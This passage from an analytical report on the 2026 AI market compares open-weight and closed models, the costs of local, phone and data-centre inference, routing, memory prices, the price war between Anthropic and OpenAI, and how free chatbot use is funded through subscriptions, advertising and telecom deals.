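An open-weight model may be too big to run locally. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic so much money. Models of this class are too big for a laptop. In the first seven months of 2026, the largest open model that Chinese laboratories released each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (华尔街见闻, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Even at half a byte per parameter, the smallest of these needs 377 gigabytes of memory.

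The best open models are not far behind the closed ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reports longer lags for some skills, such as six to seven months for computer security and about seven for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

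*The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) compares models by the longest task, in hours of human work, that they can complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so open models' 4.4-month lag means that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model will do for tasks under eight hours. That covers most of what people ask for, but not the long agent jobs that cost the most.

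Laptop-sized models are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best model that fit on one gaming graphics card matched the leading models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer because developers tune small models to do well on tests. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicts that one such card will match GLM 5.2, among the largest open models of mid-2026, in about 18 months. Osman advocates local AI, and the large models will also have improved by then.

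Still, the models that fit on a laptop have improved a lot, largely because of the mixture-of-experts design. As explained earlier, a single user's generation speed is at most the memory's bandwidth divided by the bytes read per token. Apple's M4 Max chip can read 546 gigabytes a second. For an ordinary model with 27 billion parameters at half a byte each, it must read 13.5 gigabytes per token, so it can write at most 40 tokens a second. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so the limit is 364 tokens a second. A cheaper laptop with a fifth of the bandwidth could still reach 73 if it has about 18 gigabytes of memory free for the whole model.

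People who use local models are enthusiastic about them. The programmer's blog post *Local Models Within Reach* reports that Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 fits on a high-end laptop and can do reasoning and tool use that the author could not get reliably from a smaller model the previous summer. According to the website AI World, a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory runs a 30-billion-parameter coding model at a usable speed. Most laptops have much less memory than that.

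Phones run much smaller models. In *The Battery Price of edge AI*, Guégain and Coignion (2026) tested models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on a Pixel 8 and an iPhone 14, each compressed to 2, 4 or 6 bits per parameter. The iPhone could not finish the test with one of the 18 compressed models. Four bits worked best on both phones. Using two bits roughly halved accuracy and didn't reliably save energy.

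### Accuracy for each watt

Batteries, heat and electricity bills limit what a personal machine can do, so some researchers measure a model's accuracy relative to the power it draws. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) gave more than 20 small models about a million questions, half from real chatbot conversations and most of the rest from a collection of reasoning problems. They divided the share of successful answers by the average power in watts.

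In 2023 the best local model answered 23.2 per cent of the questions successfully, on a workstation card drawing about 290 watts. In 2025 the best one, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, answered 71.3 per cent successfully, on an Apple M4 Max drawing about 170 watts. Accuracy rose 3.1-fold and power fell by a factor of 1.7, so accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold. Choosing the best local model for each question would have produced good answers to 88.7 per cent of them.

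These figures somewhat overstate how well local models perform. For chat, a language model judged each local answer against one from Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, and a tie counted as a success. Most of the tests used single questions with no follow-up. Users also can't know in advance which of 20 models will be right, so the 71.3 per cent figure is a better estimate of the success rate one user could have had in late 2025. Even with the best model chosen each time, success varied by subject, from over 93 per cent in creative fields to about 60 per cent in architecture and engineering.

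Data centres remain more efficient than local machines. When each machine handled one question at a time, Nvidia's B200 delivered 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as Apple's M4 Max, and 1.6 to 2.3 times as much per unit of energy because it finished sooner. Processing 64 questions at once raised a data-centre chip's accuracy per unit of energy by another 11 to 20 times.

Guégain and Coignion found the same pattern on phones. On average, a phone used three times as much energy per token as a server handling 100 requests together. A server handling one request at a time used 5.4 times as much as the batched server, so a company that sets up its own server for a few people may use more energy per token than their phones would. *EnerInfer* (2026) presents a partial remedy, software that runs the chip and memory more slowly when the user doesn't need full speed. It produced 38 per cent more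 tokens from the same energy, with no loss of accuracy.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of generating answers on a phone, because every charge also wears down the battery. Guégain and Coignion assume that a phone lasts 1,000 full charges and assign each token a share of the emissions from making the phone. By their estimate, a phone emits five to seven times as much carbon per token as a batched server, and most of the phone's emissions come from its manufacture.

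The same reasoning gives a cost in dollars. Judging by the carbon figure for a small Llama model on the iPhone 14, a million tokens use about five and a half full charges, or 0.54 per cent of the phone's life. On a $586 phone, that is about $3.20 of wear and little more than a cent of electricity, which makes local tokens more expensive than Luna's. This estimate is high, since many people replace a phone before its battery wears out, and a new battery costs far less than a new phone. Somebody who reads 360,000 tokens a month would add only two charges a month.

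### Sending the easy requests to the small model

Users can combine local and hosted models through routing, which means sending each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it. A model on a laptop might rewrite an email, for example, while a large hosted model checks a tax calculation. The blog post *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good* describes how its writer does this by hand, switching his agent between a model on his gaming laptop and DeepSeek's V4 Flash on OpenRouter.

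Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of 80.2 million requests, with four small models running on M4 Max machines and Qwen3-235B on a data-centre chip in batches of 16. Their results follow a simple rule:

saving = *h* × *s* × (1 − *r*)

Here *s* is the share of requests that a small model can answer, *h* is the share of those requests that the router identifies, and *r* is the cost of a local answer as a fraction of the cost of a hosted one. In the simulation, *s* was 0.807 and *r*, calculated from the results, was about 0.086. With these values, a perfect router would save 74 per cent of the cost. A router that identifies 80 per cent of the requests the small model can answer would save 59 per cent, and one that identifies 60 per cent would save about 44 per cent.

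This is the strongest quantitative support for dispersal, but the simulated routers made only harmless mistakes, because they sent the request to the large model whenever they were wrong. A real router also sends some hard requests to the small model. If a hosted answer costs 1 cent, the 80 per cent router saves 0.59 cents per request. But if one request in a hundred gets a bad local answer that wastes a minute of somebody's time, at $60 an hour, the average loss is 1 cent per request, which is more than the router saves.

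Agents make routing harder still. In November 2026 they sent 79 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, up from 19 per cent in December 2025, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). An agent can reread its own history almost for free on a local machine that keeps the results of processing it. But a different model can't use those results, so if the agent gets stuck and hands a 200,000-token history to GPT-6.2 Astra, the first reading costs $1.60, compared with 8 cents if the history were already in Astra's cache. A router for agents therefore does better to pick a model at the start and stay with it.

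Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, would take routing much further by replacing the single large model with many specialists, mostly of 3 to 32 billion parameters, each trained on carefully chosen material from one field. A small general model would split up a question about a new drug, for example, and pass the parts to a legal specialist and a biochemical one. Since only the specialists needed for a question would run, they expect phones and other small devices to handle the work. The paper is a research programme, and its case rests on the idea that large general models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, but programming is where customers spend most.

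### Dearer memory

Local models need memory, and AI data centres are buying it up. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that IDC estimates supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the world's available capacity for the two main kinds of memory chip. New capacity will probably go to servers first, and IDC doesn't expect the shortage to ease before the second half of 2028.

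Average PC prices rose by about 20 per cent in the first three quarters of 2026, and IDC expects fourth-quarter prices to be 34.8 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *等等党死心了！内存危机引爆PC大涨价* (2026). IDC expects a further rise of 15.7 per cent in 2027. If the price of the $4,000 machine rose by 34.8 per cent, it would have to generate 58 tokens a second to break even, instead of 43. The averages probably overstate the rise for any particular machine, because they also go up when cheap PCs disappear from the market. Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now?*, reports IDC's view that memory costs have "decapitated" the low end of the PC market and that sales would not recover even if demand for AI cooled.

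The forecast for phones is similar. IDC expects the average price to reach $586 in 2026, up 28.7 per cent, and $682 in 2027. It expects about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Forecasts like these shift quickly. *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) gave the forecast as of August. By December, IDC had reduced the expected drop to 14 per cent but cut its forecast for 2027 by 72 million phones.

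Higher memory prices also make servers more expensive, but a large provider with a long contract is affected later than someone buying a laptop. People who already own a suitable machine gain, because it would now cost more to replace and would sell for more second-hand.

### Models that somebody else pays for

Competition between hosts makes it hard for the companies that train open-weight models to recover their training costs. Suppose training costs $100 million and competition leaves a margin of 4 cents per million tokens. The developer would have to serve 2.5 quadrillion tokens to recover that cost, which is ten weeks of all the traffic on OpenRouter in late November 2026. Meanwhile, other hosts would be selling the same model without having paid to train it. Low prices for open-weight models therefore last only as long as some developers have another reason to publish their models.

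Nvidia and AMD, which make AI chips, each added more than 200 models to Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026, more than anyone else. Hugging Face thinks these models, many of them adapted to the companies' own chips, serve partly as advertisements for the hardware, according to 华尔街见闻. A chip company gains whenever people run more models, whoever owns them. But most American open models with over 100 billion parameters were adaptations of Chinese ones, so American users of large open models depend heavily on a few Chinese laboratories continuing to publish.

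Nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded, but its developer may never release another, and within a year or so the old one would be far behind. Users would find it hard to continue developing the model themselves, because none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the full information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. Governments can also restrict open models. Mozilla reports that in the summer of 2026 the US government considered banning open-weight models but decided against it.

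## Which models and companies are gaining: shares, prices and margins

If serving at scale favours a few large companies, they should take most of the money and keep prices well above costs. If charging for every use drives customers from closed models to open-weight and local ones, the number of sellers should grow and margins should shrink. Both patterns appear in the data, partly because nobody counts the whole market.

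### What the counts cover

OpenRouter publishes the most detailed figures, but Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that it handles just under 1 per cent of the market for running language models. Its customers can switch models without signing a new contract, so it probably attracts price-conscious customers, which would make cheap models look more popular than they are among all paying customers.

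Local use biases the counts the other way, because no one receives a record when a model runs on somebody's laptop. Nagle and Yue consider a complete count of open-model use nearly impossible.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Tokens that developers buy through one marketplace | Chat subscriptions, direct contracts with AI companies, local use |
| Azure, as Demirer and colleagues used it | Firms' use of models on Microsoft's cloud up to June 2025 | Anthropic's models, which Azure did not yet sell |
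| Vercel's gateway | Tokens that pass through one web company's service | The same as OpenRouter |
| Ramp | Dollars that its business customers spend on AI | Households, free use, local use, firms that don't use Ramp |
| AI companies' revenue | Dollars from all paying customers | Free use, and companies that publish no figures |

Companies can also rank differently by tokens than by revenue. In the week ending 18 August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was third on OpenRouter by tokens and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was ninth, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company for investors. Luna then cost $0.20 per million input tokens, while Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 costs $4. At those prices, Opus 5.5 would bring in twice as much revenue as Luna from a tenth as many input tokens.

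### More sellers and quick turnover in 2025

Demirer and colleagues found that the number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter rose from 27 to 90 during 2025. Most of the new hosts served open-weight models, some of which had more than 20 hosts. The number of developers with models on the platform rose from 43 to 85, but the number of closed-model developers hardly changed. Entry was therefore much easier for companies that could download a model or build on someone else's than for those that wanted to sell their own closed model.

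A model typically held first place for only a few months. The ten most popular models at the end of the year had only 20 per cent of the market four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led on OpenRouter at some point in the year. Promotions may explain some of this turnover, since OpenRouter works with developers to test new models and offer discounts.

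Individual firms' choices of model change less than the market as a whole. In any month, more than half of the firms in the study used only one model. The share using several doubled from about 25 per cent to 50 per cent between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms sent more than 90 per cent of their tokens to one model. Demirer and colleagues infer that firms try other models without dividing their work among them. A seller can therefore have nearly all of a customer's business and still lose it within months when a better model appears.

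### Why customers kept paying more for closed models

Open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with the same test scores, according to Demirer and colleagues, yet they never handled more than 30 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025. Their share grew until August and then fell. Nagle and Yue similarly found that closed models had 80 per cent of the tokens on average, at six times the price of open ones.

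Those two numbers determine the division of the money. If an open-weight token costs 1 unit and a closed one costs 6, closed models take

(0.8 × 6) / (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1) = 96 per cent

of the spending. Nagle and Yue report over 95 per cent. Developers of open-weight models could double their share of tokens without taking much revenue from the closed companies.

Closed models cost more but scored only about 10 per cent higher on tests on average, and open models caught up within three to six months. Many customers paid for a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and scored higher. Nagle and Yue calculated what those customers would have saved by switching. If a customer spends $100 on a closed model, and a higher-scoring open model would process the same number of tokens for $30, switching would save $70.

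On OpenRouter alone, forgone savings in 2025 were between $104 million and $146 million, or 57 to 80 per cent of all spending there, depending on how they matched the models. They then applied those percentages to the whole market. Savings of about 70 per cent in a market of $35.1 billion come to $24.8 billion a year. The total falls to $20.1 billion at the lowest savings rate, and rises to $48.3 billion at the highest rate with their largest estimate of the market, $60.4 billion.

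The $24.8 billion figure is less certain than the price gap it is based on. It depends on the assumption that the 99 per cent of the market outside OpenRouter wastes money at the same rate. It also compares models only on price and test scores, so money spent on any other advantage of a closed model counts as waste. Nagle and Yue acknowledge both limits and don't claim that customers are behaving irrationally.

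A customer might sensibly pay more for a model whose work needs less checking. Suppose a programmer spends $20 a month on a closed model and could get similar test scores from an open one for $3.20. Switching saves $16.80, which is about 17 minutes of the programmer's time at $60 an hour. If the open model's extra mistakes take up more than 17 minutes a month, the closed one is cheaper. For a company that spends $100 million a year on tokens, the same 84% saving is worth $84 million, enough to pay a large team to test the alternatives and fix what goes wrong. Large buyers should therefore be the quickest to switch to open models.

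Nagle and Yue also suggest that customers may find switching difficult, trust familiar brands or avoid foreign models, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Switching is probably easy for a software company that sends requests through a marketplace and harder for a law firm whose staff have learned one assistant. Purchasing habits also matter, since companies can buy Claude through their existing cloud suppliers without having to approve a new one, as Sacra points out.

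Reluctance to use foreign models may be partly about data. Sacra reports that American hosts such as Fireworks run Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on machines in the United States and keep none of the customer's text. That addresses the worry that a customer's documents will end up in China, but not distrust of the model itself.

### Chinese open-weight models in 2026

Open-weight models' share of tokens had clearly grown by the summer of 2026. CNBC reported in July that Chinese open-weight models handled 46 per cent of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter. In August, open-weight models of all origins processed 56 per cent of tokens on Vercel's gateway. The size of the increase is uncertain because these figures come from different groups of customers than the 2025 averages.

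Their share of spending was much smaller. If a Chinese open-weight token still cost a sixth as much as other tokens, their 46 per cent of tokens would account for about 12 per cent of spending. The price gap has changed since 2025, so this is only a rough estimate.

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight AI models. They found that start-ups and large companies were adopting the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt, and named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as examples (reported in The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026).

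OpenRouter's token counts can miss some use of Chinese models. Cursor sells Composer 2.5 as its own model, but Sacra reports that Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. OpenRouter doesn't count the tokens that programmers generate with Composer inside Cursor, and those programmers may not know that the model is based on a Chinese one.

The House chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want the government to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models. A ban limited to federal work would still let most private companies use the models, though some would presumably drop them everywhere to avoid keeping two systems. Meta had already published the parameters of Muse Spark Open in October, and calls it the most capable American open-weight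 model so far. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, reports that the model has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers.

Patience argues that open-weight models can push down prices without winning customers. Suppose an open model does a job for 10 cents, and a closed model makes fewer mistakes, which saves the customer 6 cents' worth of checking. The customer will pay up to 16 cents for the closed model. If a new open model at the same price halves the difference in mistakes, the customer will pay only up to 13 cents. If the closed seller cuts its price to 13 cents, it keeps the customer and market shares don't change, but its margin shrinks. Share figures alone therefore understate the pressure from open models.

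### The price war over large customers

OpenAI cut its list prices sharply in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic and Meta later matched the price of its cheapest model. AI companies competed for large customers mostly through private contracts. The Information's *Anthropic's Margin is OpenAI's Opportunity* gave figures for Rippling, which sells personnel software and employs hundreds of engineers. In May, Anthropic's models did 57 per cent of their coding work and OpenAI's did 16 per cent. By October, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *AI*, OpenAI's share was 52 per cent and Anthropic's had fallen to 18 per cent. Rippling's chief executive said the company wanted to cut costs and OpenAI was cheaper.

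Parekh relays another case from the same reporting. Replit, whose customers build software by describing it to a model, had planned to stay with Anthropic. OpenAI offered it more than 30 per cent off a contract worth over $100 million a year, while Anthropic refused to extend an earlier discount unless Replit committed to spending more. Replit moved most of its AI spending to OpenAI. Changing the code took hours, less time than Replit had spent negotiating its previous contract with Anthropic.

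OpenAI offered DataCamp, a training company, 40 per cent off its models if DataCamp's programmers used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, instead of Claude Code. An American bank got 500 ChatGPT seats for roughly $40,000 a year, the same amount it had been paying for 250. That is under $7 a month per seat, about a third of the usual price.

These customers had moved or were thinking about it, so their cases don't show how many others stayed. One of them, Atomicwork, which automates IT support, still expects to spend about $2 million on Claude Code this year, compared with almost $300,000 on Codex. But the cases do show that a large buyer with its own engineers can leave a leading supplier within days. That is evidence against the view that a big lead in customers protects a company's prices.

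Anthropic has also lost business by competing with its customers. Spellbook, the contract software maker described earlier, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling a legal product that reviews contracts, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. An application maker that can switch suppliers is less exposed to a margin squeeze, as long as at least one good supplier isn't a rival. Parekh adds that some of Anthropic's biggest customers, including Microsoft and Meta, are building their own alternatives.

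Companies that resell tokens have the strongest reason to switch. If Replit charges its users $100 for work that costs it $70 in tokens, it keeps $30. A 30 per cent discount cuts the token bill to $49 and raises what Replit keeps by 70 per cent, to $51. A bank that uses the same tokens in its own offices also saves $21, but that is a trivial part of its costs.

### Which company earns more

Anthropic took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Quarterly growth fell from 144 per cent to 47 per cent.

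In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share filing, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic lost ground because customers disliked several of its models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. In *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) suggests that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products may be close to saturation. Lower prices explain little of the slowdown. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimated its price cuts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Adding that back would raise growth only from 47 to 52 per cent.

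Comparisons between Anthropic and OpenAI usually use annualised revenue, a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year. In late November, Parekh put Anthropic at $81 billion and OpenAI at about $70 billion, while Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, put OpenAI near $50 billion. Axios had reported in October that the higher figure counts sales made through partners in full, as Anthropic's accounts do. When both companies' partner sales are counted in full, Anthropic earns about 54 per cent of their combined revenue. Using the lower OpenAI figure would raise Anthropic's share to 62 per cent, but partner sales would then be counted differently for each company. Among the American businesses that Ramp tracks, the two were about level by October, according to Parekh.

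Two companies with combined annualised sales of $150 billion are taking most of the money that closed models earn from outside customers. Much of it comes from a small group of buyers who can demand discounts. Sacra reports that 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 over the year to September provided 74 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though only 21 per cent in the third quarter.

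Anthropic's reliance on usage-based sales exposes it to falling token prices, as Kedrosky (2026) points out in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*. These sales brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months, or 79 per cent of the total, compared with $6.9 billion from subscriptions. If Anthropic's average price had been 10 per cent lower in the third quarter and use had stayed the same, it would have lost about $1.3 billion, more than twice its actual operating loss. A subscription seller can cut its token prices without changing its monthly fee, as OpenAI did in July.

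### What Anthropic's margins measure

Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* highlights a margin that would be normal for an ordinary software company. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, which leaves 85 per cent of revenue. The figure is therefore almost certainly a gross margin, which excludes research, salaries and marketing. DeepSeek's 85 per cent, described earlier, was hypothetical because it treated every token as sold at full price, whereas Anthropic's is based on what customers actually paid.

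Other estimates are lower. Anthropic told partners it earned a gross margin of around 75 per cent on its existing models, according to Parekh. PitchBook (2026) estimated 44 per cent for the second quarter, but it made that estimate from computing data, before Anthropic published its accounts.

Anthropic's preferred measure, which it calls compute efficiency, divides revenue by everything it spends on computing and infrastructure, including what it uses to develop new models. As Tully reports, the ratio was 2.08 in the second quarter. It fell to 1.72 in the third, when Anthropic spent $9.9 billion to earn $17.0 billion. The ratio is easier to compare with a margin in this form:

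share of revenue left after computing = 1 − 1 / ratio

A ratio of 2.08 leaves 52 per cent of revenue, and one of 1.72 leaves 42 per cent. Sacra warns that the ratio doesn't establish a gross margin, because it includes spending on things other than serving customers.

| Costs subtracted from Anthropic's revenue | Period in 2026 | Share of revenue left |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | First half | 85% |
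| All computing and infrastructure | Second quarter | 52% |
| All computing and infrastructure | Third quarter | 42% |
| All operating costs | Second quarter | 8% |
| All operating costs | Third quarter | −3% |

Each percentage is also the price cut that would eliminate the margin if customers bought no more than before. In the third quarter, Anthropic could have cut its prices by 42 per cent and still paid for its computing, but it would have had no money left for staff.

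Most of the computing isn't for customers. Sacra's figures imply that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Serving customers can account for at most $2.4 billion of that, so at least $6.5 billion went elsewhere, mainly to research and new models. (This is less than the $9.7 billion of research spending mentioned earlier, which presumably includes salaries and other costs as well as computing.)

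Before the summer, Anthropic's computing costs were falling relative to its revenue, which fits the argument for concentration. Parekh calculates from the filing that the company spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. Over the year to that quarter, revenue grew almost 15-fold while computing costs grew fourfold. A company with a tenth of the sales would struggle to keep research costs to as small a share of revenue.

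The ratio fell from 2.08 to 1.72 in the third quarter, reversing some of that gain. Anthropic attributed the fall mainly to the $5 billion it spent on expensive short-term computing. With the same usage but no price cuts, the ratio would have been 1.78, so the cuts explain only about a sixth of the fall.

### How much power over prices this gives

Keeping customers when a rival charges less is a better sign of pricing power than a high gross margin, because the margin also has to pay for research.

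By the pricing formula in the previous section, a seller's most profitable margin is 1/ε, where ε is its customers' price elasticity. A margin of 85 per cent corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.18, which describes customers who hardly react to price. Replit and Rippling don't fit that description. A seller with both kinds of customer earns most by keeping its published price high and giving private discounts to those who would otherwise leave, as OpenAI did and as Anthropic had done for Replit. List prices therefore overstate what large customers pay, and comparisons based on them overstate the price gap between open and closed models for those customers.

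Based on average costs, Anthropic could apparently have afforded to match OpenAI's offer. If tokens that sell for $100 cost $15 to serve, a 30 per cent discount still leaves $55 on $70 of revenue, a margin of 79 per cent. But Anthropic was buying extra capacity at high short-term prices, and serving Replit at a discount might have meant renting more of that capacity or turning away a customer who paid the full rate.

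OpenAI has projected computing costs well above its revenue for 2026, Parekh reports, so its investors are in effect paying for part of its discounts. OpenAI could raise prices for Rippling and Replit again once it needs to cover its costs, but customers who left Anthropic in a few days could leave OpenAI just as quickly.

A seller needs a lot of cash to compete this way. Anthropic had $112 billion in cash and similar holdings at the end of June, and Kedrosky notes that it earned $1.1 billion in interest in six months, more than its operating loss. A small host that earns a few cents per million tokens can't sell below cost for long. If the price war lasts, it could drive out many of the 90 hosts that Demirer and colleagues counted, though anyone else could still run the open-weight models those hosts serve.

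## Who pays for free use: advertising, limits and cheap plans

More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and most of them pay nothing. Each free answer costs OpenAI money, so someone else has to pay for it.

### What a free user costs

Suppose it costs $1 to process a million tokens. A free user who sends 60 messages a month, each using 1,500 tokens including the answer, uses 90,000 tokens and costs 9 cents a month. An agent that uses 5 million tokens on a single task costs $5, about as much as four and a half years of that user's chats. Even if caching made the agent's tokens 80 per cent cheaper, the task would cost about as much as 11 months of chat.

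A billion such users would cost about $1.1 billion a year. If each of them also gave an agent one task a month, the bill would rise by $60 billion, which is more than OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion, by the lower estimate given earlier. A company can therefore afford to offer nearly everybody free chat, but not free agents.

Nine cents is probably too high for a small model. If each message has 1,000 tokens of prompt and 500 of answer, 60 messages on GPT-5.6 Luna cost 24 cents at its July 2026 launch price and 4.8 cents after the price cut of 30 July. A week later, OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that free users would get Luna with unlimited text chats. In February, free users could send ten messages every five hours before ChatGPT moved them to a smaller model, according to FreeAcademy's *ChatGPT Free Plan* (2026).

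The same 60 messages a month would have cost $1.20 per user on GPT-5.6 Sol, then the flagship. For a billion users, that comes to $14.4 billion a year, which is a good reason to keep Sol for subscribers.

These figures use list prices and leave out images, voice, web searches and staff. OpenAI is privately held and doesn't publish full accounts, so nobody outside the company knows what its free users cost.

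### Subscribers who cover the rest

The traditional way to pay for a free tier is to persuade some of its users to subscribe. If a subscriber brings in *m* dollars a month more than he costs, and a free user costs *f*, the free tier breaks even when the share of users who subscribe is

*f* / (*m* + *f*)

The $20 assistant described earlier, with one heavy user in ten, left the company $4.40 per subscriber. If each free user cost 9 cents, two subscribers in every hundred users would be enough to cover the free users. If each free user also ran one agent task a month, the company would need 54 subscribers in every hundred users.

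Limits on the free plan help sell the paid one. When free users run out of images, ChatGPT shows them a notice with a button to buy Plus, the $20 plan, and upgrading resets their limits immediately, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*.

Cheap plans are meant for people who won't pay $20 a month. OpenAI first tried ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025, at 399 rupees (about $4.50) a month (Willison, 2026), and brought it to the United States in January 2026 at $8. A subscriber in Delhi costs about as much to serve as one in Chicago, so the lower price in India leaves less money to cover the cost of free users, but it may attract people who would otherwise pay nothing.

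Go then had ten times the free plan's limits for messages, file uploads and images, according to iClarified (2026). Text chats have been unlimited on both plans since August, which removes one of the main reasons to buy Go. Go subscribers still get more uploads, images, voice and storage. In September, however, OpenAI moved them to a smaller voice model, according to its release notes.

Google cut the price of its entry plan, AI Plus, from $7.99 to $4.99 a month in June 2026 and doubled the plan's storage to 400 gigabytes (Gizchina, *Google AI Plus Is Now $4.99 a Month*, 2026). At $1 per million tokens, the new fee would just cover one of the agent tasks above. In October Google announced that AI Plus subscribers would lose Gemini Pro, its stronger model, and keep only the smaller Flash and Flash-Lite. Subscribers who wanted to keep using Pro had to buy the next plan up, which Schenck had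 listed at $20 a month (*Google's most affordable AI plan just got much more tempting*, 2026).

*Your Google Subscription Just Lost Most Of Its Value* (Hawkins, 2026) describes the reaction on Reddit. Some subscribers said Pro was the only reason to buy the plan, and some who had paid for a year upfront called the annual plan a scam. Others thought Flash was good enough for most purposes. Oddly, Gemini can still send a free user's question to Pro if the software classifies it as needing the stronger model.

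### Advertising

A bill of 9 cents a month would cost more to collect than it brought in. Advertising lets a company earn a few cents from each user without billing them.

OpenAI began testing advertisements on 9 February 2026, for logged-in American adults on the Free and Go plans. The advertisements are labelled and appear below the answer. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to make a Caesar salad and sees an advertisement for salad dressing. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past responses to advertisements. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. OpenAI shows no advertisements to users it believes are under 18, or beside conversations about health or politics.

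In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or for results such as a sale. Suppose an advertiser pays $1 per click and one person in 200 clicks. Each advertisement shown then earns half a cent on average, so covering the cost of the 9-cent user takes 18 advertisements, fewer than one for every three answers. Covering the $5 agent task would take a thousand, and the person who started it may be away from the screen while the agent works and so not see them.

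By 31 August, ChatGPT's advertisements were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion figure extends a shopping peak over a whole year, so $2 billion, about 4 per cent of OpenAI's annualised revenue, is the safer one.

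| Annual rate of advertising revenue | Date in 2026 | Per weekly user, per month |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | End of August | 8 cents |
| $2 billion | Before the holidays | 17 cents |
| $3 billion | After Cyber Monday | 25 cents |

The figures in the last column are averages over a billion users, including subscribers who see no ads and people in countries where OpenAI doesn't yet sell ads. Even so, the August rate nearly matches the 9-cent cost in the example. Advertising may already pay for free text chat, or come close.

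Advertisers pay more to reach people who can buy more, but answering a message costs about the same anywhere. Free users in poor countries are therefore likely to remain unprofitable for longer than those in rich countries.

How well the advertisements work is less clear. Days before the $1 billion announcement, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). OpenAI answered with selected successes, such as an online shop whose advertisements brought in three times what they cost over 28 days. In *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* (2026), Battelle, whose book *The Search* chronicled Google's rise, called the announcement "thirsty" and doubted that OpenAI was repeating that rise.

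The evidence on how users react to advertisements also comes from OpenAI. In March it reported no effect on its measures of trust and said that people rarely dismissed the advertisements. It gave no numbers, and the test had been running for less than seven weeks. Free users can turn advertisements off if they accept fewer free messages a day. A TechRadar writer who tried this option wasn't sure it was worth what he gave up.

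### Phone companies and employers

Some people get a paid plan free because another company wants them as customers. In July 2025 the Indian phone company Airtel offered all of its roughly 360 million customers a year of Perplexity Pro, an AI search service. That October, Google and Jio, Airtel's larger rival, announced 18 free months of Google's AI Pro plan for Jio customers on unlimited 5G tariffs, starting with those aged 18 to 25. In November, OpenAI offered a free year of ChatGPT Go to anybody in India who signed up during a promotion.

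The companies haven't said who pays whom. The phone company hopes that fewer customers will leave, and the AI company gets users it would otherwise have to find by advertising. If a tenth of Airtel's customers took up the offer and each cost 9 cents a month, serving them would cost about $39 million a year. If each of them also ran one agent task a month, the yearly cost would be $2.2 billion.

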